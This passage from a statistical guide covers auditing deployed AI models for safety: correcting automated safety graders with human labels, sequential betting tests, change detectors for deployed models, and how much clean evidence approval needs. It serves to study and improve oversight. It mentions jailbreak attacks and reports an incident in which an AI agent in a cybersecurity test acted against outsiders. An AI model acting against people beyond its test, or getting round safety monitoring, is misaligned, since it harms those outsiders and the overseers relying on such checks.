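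The formula also can't recover failures from a grader that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for AI agents handling customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns. It raised no flags in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. For that batch, the corrected rate was zero or below at any assumed false-flag rate.

### How often graders are wrong about safety

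In published checks, safety graders have both missed unsafe answers and flagged safe ones. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take audio input, compared a grader's labels with human labels on 500 answers. The grader missed 3 of 186 unsafe answers and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, or 14%. All 43 were clear refusals followed by harmless related material, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. If those error rates held for a model that gave unsafe answers 1% of the time, the grader would flag about 14.5% of its answers.

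*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that its grader missed 9.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 3.7% of answers in a sample of 270, but both figures are percentages of all 270 answers. The published counts imply that the grader missed about 13% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe answers.

In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, three graders missed violations more often than they raised false flags, and another raised false flags more often than it missed violations. One grader, Fanar, had 14 or 20 misses for every false flag, depending on the prompt, and about 5 when the prompt included a few worked examples. An auditor who edits a grader's instructions should therefore measure its error rates again.

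A grader's error rates also vary with the kind of item. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders were better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. If an auditor switches topics as results come in, the share of items flagged may therefore change even though the model's failure rate is the same in both topics.

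*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety graders against 6,642 human labels, on answers that four open models gave to harmful requests. Most requests included an attack designed to get past the model's safety training. The graders' accuracy varied unpredictably with the model, the attack and the topic, and on average was only slightly better than chance. That average understates how accurate the graders would be in an ordinary audit, because people labelled only answers that another automated grader had already flagged. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to grade.

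The study also found that attacks that try many variations of a prompt can appear successful because the grader wrongly flags some responses. If a grader has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each passing response, 100 attempts at a harmless prompt produce at least one flag 87% of the time. Auditors who search for a model's weaknesses with an automated grader face the same problem, and should have people confirm what they find.

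A new model version can also change the grader's error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 when grading those from Gemma 3 12B. Since the correction divides by this number, a score of 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. When Fiedler applied one model's error rates to both, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

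A grader may also share the audited model's faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer, which inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that graders favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The first study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how often a grader passes a safety failure that it would also have committed. Still, an auditor shouldn't rely on a grader from the same family as the audited model without human labels of that model's answers.

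### Repairing the estimate with human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses human marks to correct the grader's average without assuming any error rates. The auditor has the grader mark every answer and has people mark a random sample of them. She then subtracts the grader's average on the sample from the human average on the sample, and adds the result to the grader's overall average.

Suppose the grader flags 244 of 10,000 answers as failures. In a random sample of 1,000, people find 5 failures and the grader flags 24. The correction is (5 − 24)/1,000 = −1.9 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 2.44% to about 0.5%. The corrected estimate is right on average however inaccurate the grader is.

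It can still be imprecise. The grader's false flags are so much more common than real failures that the standard error here is about 0.47 points, compared with 0.22 if the auditor ignored the grader and used only the 1,000 human labels. The remedy is to give the grader less weight:

estimate = human average + λ × (grader's average on all answers − grader's average on the labelled ones).

With λ = 0 the auditor ignores the grader, and with λ = 1 she uses the simple version above. The best value here is a little under 0.2.

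The correction treats human labels as the truth, but people also find some answers hard to classify. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers and, after settling their disagreements, classed 108 as ambiguous or partly compliant. The sample deliberately included many answers on which automated graders disagreed, so ordinary answers should be clearer. Still, an auditor who needs to tell a 1% failure rate from a 3% one should decide before testing whether partial compliance counts as a failure.

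### How many labels a grader can save

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) study this kind of correction when the labelled answers are a random sample. They prove that if the grader agrees with the human labels no more often than the model gives good answers, no unbiased correction saves more than half of the human labels, even with unlimited automated marks.

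The condition may sound as if it concerns only weak graders, but in a safety audit it applies to quite accurate ones. A model with a 1% failure rate gives good answers 99% of the time, so the limit applies to any grader that agrees with people on 99% of its answers or fewer. For the grader in the example, the largest possible savings are as follows:

| True failure rate | Model's pass rate | Grader's agreement with people | Most labels it can save |
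|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 16% |
| 1% | 99% | 97.9% | 27% |
| 3% | 97% | 97.8% | 51% |

The grader's agreement exceeds the model's pass rate only in the last row, where the saving is just over half. High agreement alone doesn't show that a grader is useful. If a model fails on 1% of answers, a grader that passes everything would agree with people on 99% of them but save no labels.

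Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on general-knowledge questions and on chatbot comparisons. Graders could save more than half the labels only when the strongest models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A grader can do better if marking an answer is easier than producing a good one, which may be true of some safety items. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the audited model can save up to three quarters of the labels.

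### Keeping the bet fair

A sequential audit needs a correction that still works when the auditor stops early. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, apply the correction to each bet. The auditor decides at random whether a person will label an item, with a probability π that she sets before seeing the label. If nobody labels it, her wealth changes by the multiplier for the grader's mark. If a person does, it changes by

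grader's multiplier + (human label's multiplier − grader's multiplier) / π.

Suppose an auditor wants to approve a model and bets against the null hypothesis that its failure rate is at least 3%. Each pass multiplies her wealth by 1.0045, and each failure multiplies it by 0.8545. People label every answer the grader flags and a random fifth of the rest.

| Grader's mark | Human label | Her wealth is multiplied by |
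|---|---|---|
| Pass | None | 1.0045 |
| Pass | Pass | 1.0045 |
| Pass | Failure | 0.2545 |
| Failure | Pass | 1.0045 |
| Failure | Failure | 0.8545 |

When the grader misses a failure, there is an 80% chance that nobody notices and her wealth grows slightly, and a 20% chance that she loses about three quarters of it. The average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.0045 + 0.2 × 0.2545 = 0.8545, the same as if people marked everything. The bet is therefore still fair, her wealth is still an e-process, and Ville's inequality applies whenever she stops.

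If people never labelled the answers that the grader passed, missed failures would count as evidence that the model is acceptable, and the audit could approve an unacceptable model. People could safely leave some flagged answers unlabelled, because a false flag only slows approval. In the halting test, however, false flags could lead to a false halt, so each flagged answer must have some chance of being labelled by a person. Missed failures only delay the halt.

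Her wealth must also never become negative, which limits how much she can bet. With the approval bet from the running example, where a failure divides her wealth by 3, people would have to label at least 67% of the answers that the grader passes. With smaller bets, people can label a smaller share, but the audit needs more items. In the table above, she approves a model with a 1% failure rate after about 1,090 automated marks and 240 human labels on average, compared with 326 human labels if people mark everything.

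Even if the grader flags nothing and people find no failures, the auditor needs about 99 human labels, the same number as under the zero-failure rule. More automated marks can't replace them, because only human labels can show that the grader isn't missing failures 3% of the time.

### Where to spend the human labels

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) shows that sending people the answers the grader is least sure about can be very slow. The paper's method, SOLD, tests whether a new model version is more accurate than the old one, less accurate, or the same within a tolerance δ. Each prompt scores 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score, θ, is the change in accuracy.

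SOLD runs four betting tests on the same human labels:

| Verdict | What the tests must reject |
|---|---|
| Improved | θ ≤ δ |
| Worsened | θ ≥ −δ |
| Negligible change | both θ ≥ δ and θ ≤ −δ |

Whatever the true change, a wrong verdict requires rejecting one of two true hypotheses. Each test therefore rejects only when its wealth reaches 40 instead of 20, which keeps the chance of a wrong verdict at or below 5% no matter when labelling stops.

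Neyman allocation, the usual way to choose which prompts to label, selects each prompt in proportion to the grader's uncertainty about its score. Zhou, Xie and Liu compare two prompts. On the first, the grader gives a 99% chance that only the new version is right and a 0.5% chance that only the old one is. On the second, it gives each of these outcomes a 40% chance. Neyman allocation selects the first prompt about a sixth as often as the second.

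However, the first prompt's score could be −1 when the grader predicted almost 1. People rarely label that prompt, so the correction would give such a label a very large weight. The auditor sets her bet before drawing a prompt, so she has to keep every bet small enough to survive that result. The first prompt limits her bet about eleven times as much as the second, even if the grader is right about it. SOLD avoids this by making each prompt's chance of being labelled at least proportional to how far its score could fall below the grader's prediction.

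In simulations with 3,000 prompts, a true improvement of 7 points and a tolerance of 5, SOLD needed 1,535 labels with a grader that was 84.1% accurate and 518 with one that was 99.9% accurate. Neyman allocation needed more labels as the grader improved, from 1,426 at 93.3% accuracy to 2,743 at 99.9%. These figures are for updates in which the two versions worded every answer differently, as they usually would in a safety audit. When the versions gave identical answers to 85% of prompts, those prompts needed no labels, and SOLD needed at most 159 labels on average.

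Zhou, Xie and Liu also replayed real updates on two sets of questions with known answers. On EVOUNA, a set of factual questions, random labelling without a grader needed 2.39 times as many labels as SOLD on average, and Balachandran's protocol for model updates needed 2.59 times as many. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, random labelling without a grader needed 5.41 times as many, Balachandran's protocol 6.65 times, and Neyman allocation 9.47 times. Random labelling with the grader's correction needed 1.36 times as many, so most of the saving on MMLU-Pro came from having a good grader. No method reached a wrong verdict in these 28,800 runs.

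These experiments measured accuracy, not safety. On MMLU-Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 graded versions of Llama and Mistral that were far weaker than itself, so we would not expect Dorner and colleagues' limit to apply. An auditor of a frontier model may not have a grader so much stronger than the model. Safety failures are also much rarer than wrong answers to exam questions, so even a good grader would save less.

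## Whether to test for a bad average or for a change after deployment

Once an approved model is in use, its audit has no natural end. The auditor grades a sample of live items each day. The failure rate may rise without warning, for example because the hosting company changes the software that runs the model or because users discover a new way to misuse it. By contrast, when a developer announces a new version, the auditor knows when to check for a rise.

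An auditor can test whether the average failure rate since release is too high, or whether the rate has recently gone up. Auditors who test the average usually cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Those who test for a change usually accept occasional false alarms because this lets them react much faster. They describe how often false alarms occur by the average run length, the expected number of items before a false alarm.

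### What a long good record costs

Suppose a model fails 0.5% of its first 10,000 items and 5% of the items after that. The running average takes another 1,250 items to reach the tolerated rate of 1%, and the model fails about 63 of them. A test of the average should not reject before then, because its null hypothesis is still true.

The halting bet from the running example takes even longer to detect the change. At a 0.5% failure rate, the auditor's wealth shrinks by about 1.5% with every item, so after 10,000 items her initial one unit has fallen to roughly 10⁻⁶⁴. After the change her wealth grows by about 3.6% per item, but she needs about 4,250 items to win back her losses and reach 20. She would need even more if the model had failed less often before the change.

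*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) finds the same trade-off in a more general setting. If a detector caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its detection delay grows with the length of the quiet period before the change, at first in proportion to it and later roughly with its square root. Shekhar and Ramdas conclude that detecting changes quickly requires tolerating an occasional false alarm.

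The auditor can reduce the trade-off by staggering her stake, as in the search for a failure mode. If she starts betting a share 1/[k(k + 1)] of it at each item k, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%. The good record hasn't reduced the money she starts betting around item 10,000, so she detects the change after about 480 items. However, the shares are tiny by then and keep shrinking, so the delay would be about 740 items after a million good ones.

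### Restarting the evidence

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output. In the running example, the auditor keeps a score that starts at zero. She adds ln 3, or about 1.1, for each failure and subtracts about 0.02 for each pass, as in the SPRT, but she never lets the score fall below zero, so a long run of passes doesn't offset later failures. The score equals the logarithm of her betting wealth minus the lowest value that logarithm has reached so far, as if she had started betting at the best possible moment.

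She raises an alarm when the score reaches ln A, where A is the threshold. With A = 10,000, nine failures within 42 items or twelve within 206 are enough to trigger it. After the change to a 5% failure rate, the score rises by about 0.036 per item on average, so she needs about 260 items to reach the alarm.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence from every possible starting point instead of picking the best one. If L is the multiplier for the latest item (3 for a failure, 0.98 for a pass), the statistic is

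Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × L, starting from R₀ = 0.

In betting terms, the auditor adds one unit to her money before each item and bets all of it. This also explains the run-length guarantee. If the failure rate is at most 1%, none of her bets has a positive expected profit, so her expected wealth when she stops is at most the expected number of units she has added, which equals the expected number of items. Her wealth at an alarm is at least 10,000, so the expected number of items before a false alarm is at least 10,000.

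CUSUM has the same guarantee. Its statistic is the largest of the separate wealths that Shiryaev–Roberts adds together, so it can't reach the threshold before Shiryaev–Roberts does.

This argument applies to any running statistic whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of items seen by then. Such a statistic is called an e-detector. *E-detectors* (2022) shows how to build CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts statistics from e-processes, without assuming that the data are independent or follow a known distribution. An auditor with severity scores from 0 to 10 can therefore use the betting multipliers from her confidence sequence in place of L.

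The table compares these monitors on a jump from 0.5% to 5% after 10,000 items. The delays are approximate averages.

| Monitor | Protection against false alarms at rates up to 1% | Items needed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Halting bet, threshold 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising one | 4,250 |
| Halting bet with a staggered stake | At most a 5% chance of ever raising one | 480 |
| CUSUM, threshold 10,000 | At least 10,000 items before one, on average | 260 |
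| Shiryaev–Roberts, threshold 10,000 | At least 10,000 items before one, on average | 135 |

The general guarantee is very cautious for CUSUM. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, this CUSUM would run for about 1.6 million items on average before a false alarm. A threshold of 70 is enough for an average of about 10,000 items and cuts the delay to about 120. An auditor who uses CUSUM should therefore calculate or simulate the run length instead of relying on the general guarantee.

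With a run length of 10,000 items, an auditor who grades 1,000 live items a day would have a false alarm every ten days. Multiplying the threshold by ten makes false alarms rarer and adds only about 65 items to the delay in this example. Ramdas and colleagues explain that even the best possible delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, so any good detector has a similar trade-off.

CUSUM also requires the auditor to specify a rate. If she bets on 3%, her score tends to fall when the true rate is below about 1.8%, so she will be slow to notice a rise from 0.5% to 1.5%. Shekhar and Ramdas offer a detector that looks for any change and doesn't require her to specify rates. It builds one confidence sequence forwards from the first item and another backwards from the latest, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. If each has an error probability of α, the average run length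 is at least 1/(2α). But the detector also responds to improvements and to rises the auditor would tolerate, such as one from 0.1% to 0.8%.

### Tracking the average error of deployed models

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore harmless changes. They compute an upper confidence bound on the model's error rate before release and a lower confidence sequence for its average error rate since release, and raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit even if the data keep changing, because the test concerns the average error rate over the items received so far.

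In an experiment on a model that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 50 runs per setting, the test raised no alarm on clean images. Among the distorted images, only those with shifted digits consistently reduced accuracy enough to trigger it. People would probably find those the easiest to read, so an auditor can't judge by eye which changes in the input will harm a model's accuracy.

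Tracking a deployed model's errors directly requires the right answer for every item used. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) instead train a second model to predict where the first goes wrong, then track the share of live items with a high predicted error. Across thousands of artificial shifts in four data sets, this method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The second model was poor at predicting the exact size of errors, but it only had to separate large errors from small ones.

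On census data from different US states and years, the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts. About 2% of its alarms were false, and when it detected a shift, it needed about 430 records on average. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that items wrongly flagged as errors do not become more common after release, which can't be checked without labels. In a safety audit, the assumption could fail if users started asking more medical questions and the second model flagged careful answers to them.

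Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid the assumption by using a few human labels to correct many automated ones, much as an auditor can correct a grader. They monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions, with one labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones at each time step. The questions got harder from step 200, and the average error had passed the permitted level by step 280.

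With the human labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. With the automated labels added, the alarm came earlier, at about step 500, or about 450 when they came from GPT-4.1. False alarms stayed below the 15% target in a separate test. That target is loose for an audit, and most of the experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%. A stricter limit would have delayed the alarm further.

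All three methods test the average since release, so a good early record delays their alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that restarting their test at every item turns it into a change detector. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the average run length before a false alarm is at least 1/δ. Restarting seems better if the alarm is meant to limit harm from a sudden failure. The running average is the right quantity if a regulator wants to know the total harm the model has done.

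### Watching for silent changes to an endpoint

Many companies use a model through an endpoint, an internet address to which they send prompts. The provider may change what runs at that address without telling them. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks for such changes every few hours without grading any answers.

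The system sends each prompt in a fixed set several times, 800 requests in all, and records the first token of every response as a fingerprint. It measures the distance between each new fingerprint and the baseline, then shuffles the responses between the two many times to see how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. It turns the p-values into e-values and accumulates the evidence over time. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

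Leshin and colleagues tested this on models they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour. They replaced the model with one from another family, upgraded its version, switched the software that ran it, stored its weights at lower precision, and lowered its temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each change showed up in the next fingerprint, except the temperature change, which took 18 fingerprints to detect. There were no false alarms.

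That result offers limited reassurance because the paper doesn't report how many hours of unchanged running it covers. The comparisons also share a baseline, so if the first fingerprint is unusual, every later one will look different from it. Multiplying the evidence from each comparison as if they were independent would then overstate the total evidence. The paper doesn't specify how the system combines the evidence, so it is hard to say how serious this problem is.

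The system has also monitored commercial endpoints for the open model Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of the version hosted by DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the version hosted by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. In December, an alarm led another provider, Parasail, to confirm that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. But Leshin and colleagues warn that a provider may route requests across different machines, so an endpoint can be constantly unstable without any single change.

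As with the tests for behavioural shift between versions, an alarm is only a reason to grade new items, and the absence of one is weak evidence of safety. The system checks only the first token of each answer, so it could miss a model that starts its answers exactly as before but behaves worse later in them.

### When the users change and the model does not

An alarm from live items is harder to interpret than one from fingerprints, because the prompts come from users instead of the auditor. In the earlier example, a model that fails only on medication questions has a failure rate of 1% when those questions make up 5% of the traffic. If their share rises to 15% during a flu epidemic, the failure rate rises to 3%, although the model is the same. The alarm is correct, since more users are getting dangerous answers, but the developer will find no change to the model to undo.

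Xie argues that a deployed language model is best seen as part of a larger process. Each prompt may depend on everything that came before it, and each response depends on the prompt, the history, and any documents or tools the system consults. A change in any part of this process, including the refusal rules, can shift the failure rate. Users who find a jailbreak that works will reuse it and tell others, so the model's own earlier answers may raise the failure rate.

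Fixed probe items help separate these causes. The auditor sends the same graded prompts to the model every week, alongside her sample of live items. If the failure rate rises on live items but not on the probes, the most likely cause is a change in what users ask. If it rises on both, the model or the software around it has probably changed.

However, probes become outdated as users move on to new topics and attacks. A model can keep passing last year's probes while failing the prompts people send now. The developer may also train on the probes, knowingly or not, once they have passed through its servers often enough. The auditor can replace a fraction of the probes at a time, and should run both the old and new ones on the same model before switching. Otherwise, she may mistake a harder set of probes for a worse model.

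Another approach, used in *WATCH* (2025), is to run a separate test for changes in the inputs alongside the main monitor. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the input test doesn't, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. This avoids relying on probes that become outdated, but it can't identify the cause if the traffic and the model change in the same week.

### Dependent items

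Live items also depend on each other. The halting bet and CUSUM can still work if the next item has at most a 1% chance of failure given the record so far, which is the same condition that applies when the auditor chooses items adaptively. *Bet on Features* (2026), which audits forecasting models, uses a null hypothesis of this kind.

Repeated prompts break this condition. Suppose a user who gets a forbidden answer always sends the same prompt twice more and gets it both times. The long-run failure rate may still be exactly 1%, but after the first failure in each group, the next item is certain to fail. The CUSUM with a threshold of 70, which should run for about 10,000 items before a false alarm, would then raise one about every 1,200. The auditor can avoid this particular problem by grading only one item per user or per conversation.

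### Monitors that never stopped firing

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) shows how badly dependence can disrupt a monitor. The study used an anytime-valid test to monitor a program that corrects forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather. The test ranks each new forecast error among recent ones and bets that it will be unusually large. The bet is fair if the errors are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

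At a 5% limit, no more than about 7 of the 135 runs on uncorrupted data should have raised an alarm. All 135 did, between 18 and 1,340 times each. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions of the test also raised alarms in every run. Shiryaev–Roberts with a threshold of 10,000 raised a median of 320 alarms per run, when at most about five were expected. Each alarm also made the program correct its forecasts more aggressively, which greatly worsened a brief disturbance in the weather data.

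To find the cause, Han and Qu ran null controls, which test a monitor on data that should not trigger an alarm. On independent random scores, the monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the betting procedure itself was sound. When they ran the whole forecasting program on artificial data that did not change, the monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs, so the program itself was producing scores that were not exchangeable.

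A follow-up paper, *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced the alarms on artificial data to the program's estimate of its own noise, which was still settling when monitoring began. Holding that estimate constant solved the problem on the artificial data, but every run on the real data still raised an alarm.

Overlap between forecasts was another cause of alarms. The program made a new forecast at every time step, each covering the next 96 steps, so consecutive scores shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. A single bad hour could therefore raise 96 scores in a row. In a simulation where each score used fresh outcomes, a standard version of the test raised false alarms in 2 or 3 of 60 runs. When the only change was to let the outcomes overlap, it raised false alarms in 58 or 59. Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee in this simulation. On the real data, the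 same spacing cut the share of replays with an alarm from about two thirds to 3–4%, although no guarantee applies there.

A safety auditor who grades the last 20 messages of a conversation after every new message creates the same overlap, because one bad message can affect up to 20 grades. Dividing conversations into non-overlapping blocks, or grading each conversation once, avoids this.

Han and colleagues also found that the program's adjustments could keep its own monitor from detecting a real change. The program adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked normal again. A detector that monitored the uncorrected forecasts raised an alarm within 960 steps of such a change in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without a change. A detector that monitored the corrected forecasts never raised an alarm. An auditor who keeps updating her estimate of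 the normal failure rate from recent items could miss a gradual decline in the same way.

### Null controls for an audit

An auditor can run similar controls before she relies on a monitor. She can first feed it simulated items with a failure rate of exactly 1%, which checks the code and the threshold. She can then replay graded live items from a period when the failure rate was acceptable, once in their original order and several times shuffled. If the monitor raises many more alarms in the original order than when shuffled, the items are dependent, and she should space them out or group them before grading.

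Simulation can also set the threshold, as in the CUSUM example. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) does this for tests like Han and Qu's. If the scores are exchangeable, their p-values behave like independent random numbers between 0 and 1, so the auditor can simulate any number of histories in which any alarm would be false. But a threshold set this way is valid only for exchangeable scores, and it would not have stopped the monitors from raising alarms on the real forecasts.

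The controls also need to be long enough. If a monitor raises no alarm in 60 runs, its chance of a false alarm per run could still be almost 5%. To show that the average run length is at least 10,000 items, an auditor needs about 30,000 items without an alarm, all from a period when they are confident the model was acceptable. Few auditors will have that many graded live items when monitoring begins, so most will have to base the first run length they state mostly on simulation, and they should revise it as real items accumulate.

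## How much evidence is enough to halt or to approve

The 5% error limits in the running example are only a convention. An auditor has to choose limits that suit the harm in question, and someone has to decide whether the model stays in use while the results are inconclusive.

### Whether the model runs in the meantime

An audit can stay undecided for a long time, especially if the model's failure rate lies between the tolerated rate of 1% and the unacceptable rate of 3%. Meanwhile, one rule lets the model run until the auditor rejects the hypothesis that its failure rate is at most 1%, while the other keeps it out of use until she rejects the hypothesis that the rate is at least 3%.

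People who favor letting a model run point out that withholding it can also do harm. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that surgical robots would take over human work that often goes wrong, so even a moderately dependable robot could lower the current risk. A model that answers medical questions may likewise be safer than whatever its users would otherwise consult. Auditors also lose evidence while a model is withheld, because they can't sample live conversations if nobody is using it.

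People who would make a model wait until somebody shows it is safe reply that users never agreed to be test subjects and that some harms can't be undone. They also worry that letting the model run until somebody proves it unsafe rewards its developer for a small, slow audit, whereas making it wait gives the developer a reason to pay for a fast one. Littlewood and Strigini take this side for safety-critical software. They think that where engineers quantify other risks, software should also have to meet a numerical target, with a rigorous demonstration that it does.

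Suppose the model would handle a million conversations a day and the auditor grades 20 items a day. With a 3% failure rate, the SPRT takes about 230 items, or 12 days, and the model fails about 345,000 times if it runs during the test. With a 1% rate, the test takes about 297 items, or 15 days, and delaying release until it ends denies users 15 million conversations, 99% of them harmless. Few people would accept that delay to prevent rude answers, but most would accept it to prevent usable help with a weapon, and for that they would want a tolerated rate far below 1%. The burden of proof can therefore differ between behaviours in the same audit, provided that the auditor assigns it before testing.

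### From losses to error limits

Equal error limits make sense only if the two errors are about equally bad. Suppose the auditor uses the one-look plan with 521 items, considers failure rates of 1% and 3% equally likely, and sets the loss at 10 units for a false halt and 100 for a false approval. The table gives exact binomial probabilities for several cutoffs.

| Halt at | False-halt probability | False-approval probability | Expected loss |
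|---|---|---|---|
| 7 failures | 26.9% | 0.5% | 1.57 |
| 8 failures | 15.5% | 1.2% | 1.35 |
| 9 failures | 8.2% | 2.5% | 1.67 |
| 10 failures | 3.9% | 4.9% | 2.66 |

She should halt at 8 failures. That cutoff has a 15.5% chance of a false halt, but it reduces the chance of a false approval to 1.2% and halves the expected loss compared with the original cutoff of 10. At even odds, a cutoff of 10 is the best choice only if a false approval is less than about 1.75 times as bad as a false halt, so an auditor who adopts it because 5% is customary is acting as if she believed that.

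The best cutoff depends as much on the odds that a model is unacceptable as on the losses. If only one model in ten is unacceptable, the best cutoff for the same losses is 10 again, because false approvals are rarer.

The auditor can also reduce false approvals by testing more items, while keeping false halts at 5%. If she lowers the permitted false-approval probability in the SPRT from 5% to 0.5%, a model needs 258 clean items for approval instead of 145. By Wald's approximation, the average length of the test rises from 287 to about 524 items for a good model with a 1% failure rate, but only from 201 to about 224 for a bad one with a 3% rate.

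### Pausing on weaker evidence

A mistaken week-long pause does much less harm than a mistaken withdrawal, and further testing can correct it. The auditor can therefore pause the model on weaker evidence than she would need to withdraw it.

With the halting bet, she could pause the model when her wealth reaches 5 and withdraw it at 20. Two failures within 30 items, or three within 85, are enough for a pause. If the true failure rate is 3%, the pause comes after about 150 items on average, and the withdrawal after about 260. By Ville's inequality, a model at the tolerated rate has at most a 20% chance of ever being paused. The limit on false withdrawals stays at 5% because she carries the same wealth forward from the pause.

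She should also decide beforehand how a pause ends, or it may become permanent on weak evidence. She could, for example, resume use of the model when her wealth falls back to 1. From a wealth of 5, this takes 79 clean items. Those items can't come from live traffic while the model is out of use, so she needs stored conversations that resemble that traffic.

Some events justify a pause before anyone has estimated how often they happen. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an AI agent in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against people outside the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ended all the evaluation runs within an hour of the first alert and disabled internal access to the most capable models. They then spent days reviewing the other runs. AISI could stop after one confirmed case because that case disproved the assumption that the agents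 would leave outsiders alone.

### What a clean record can show about rare harms

Approval is much harder when a single failure would be serious. If a model passes all n items, the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below p once (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 5%, which takes about 3/p items.

| Failure rate to rule out | Items needed with no failures | Items needed with one failure | Time for a clean record at 1,000 items a day |
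|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | Under a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | About 4.7 million | 8 years |

No stopping rule can approve a model on fewer items than the clean-record column lists. A model that fails at exactly the stated rate has more than a 5% chance of passing any smaller number of items in a row, so approving it sooner would break the error limit. The zero-failure rule, which bets everything on passes, reaches this minimum, and the other bets need more items.

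Even a failure rate of one in a million can matter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, notes that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At that rate, every billion queries would produce a thousand failures. OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates before release how often a model will misbehave on prompts like those of real users, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

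Software engineers met this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer with no other information about it. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Under a uniform prior on the failure rate, a system that has run without failure has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. An observer must therefore see a billion hours without a failure before the median time to the next one is a billion hours. The same reasoning applies to an audit of discrete items, where 299 clean items leave only a 0.03% chance that the next million will all be clean.

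A stronger prior would help if the auditor had good grounds for it, such as the developer's record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini show that such a record usually adds little. After n successes in n attempts, an observer who started with no opinion gives the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. After six acceptable models in a row, the seventh would have a 7 in 8 chance of being acceptable, assuming it resembles the other six. They conclude that anyone who wants very high confidence after a feasible amount of testing must be nearly that confident before testing begins.

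In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same demonstration takes 16 days.

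Language models are closer to this exception than aircraft are, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must check every answer, which can take longer than running the system. At $0.20 per human review, the figure Ao and colleagues used as an illustration, checking 30,000 answers would cost $6,000 and checking 3 million about $600,000. A large developer could afford that for short answers, but it is much less realistic for agent runs that last for hours.

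### After a failure and a fix

After a serious failure, the developer will usually fix the model and ask for another test. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this situation for a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown software. The software had to be shown, with 99% confidence, to fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands to shut the reactor down, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure. The regulator would not accept a system with a known fault, however good its record. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and run the original test again.

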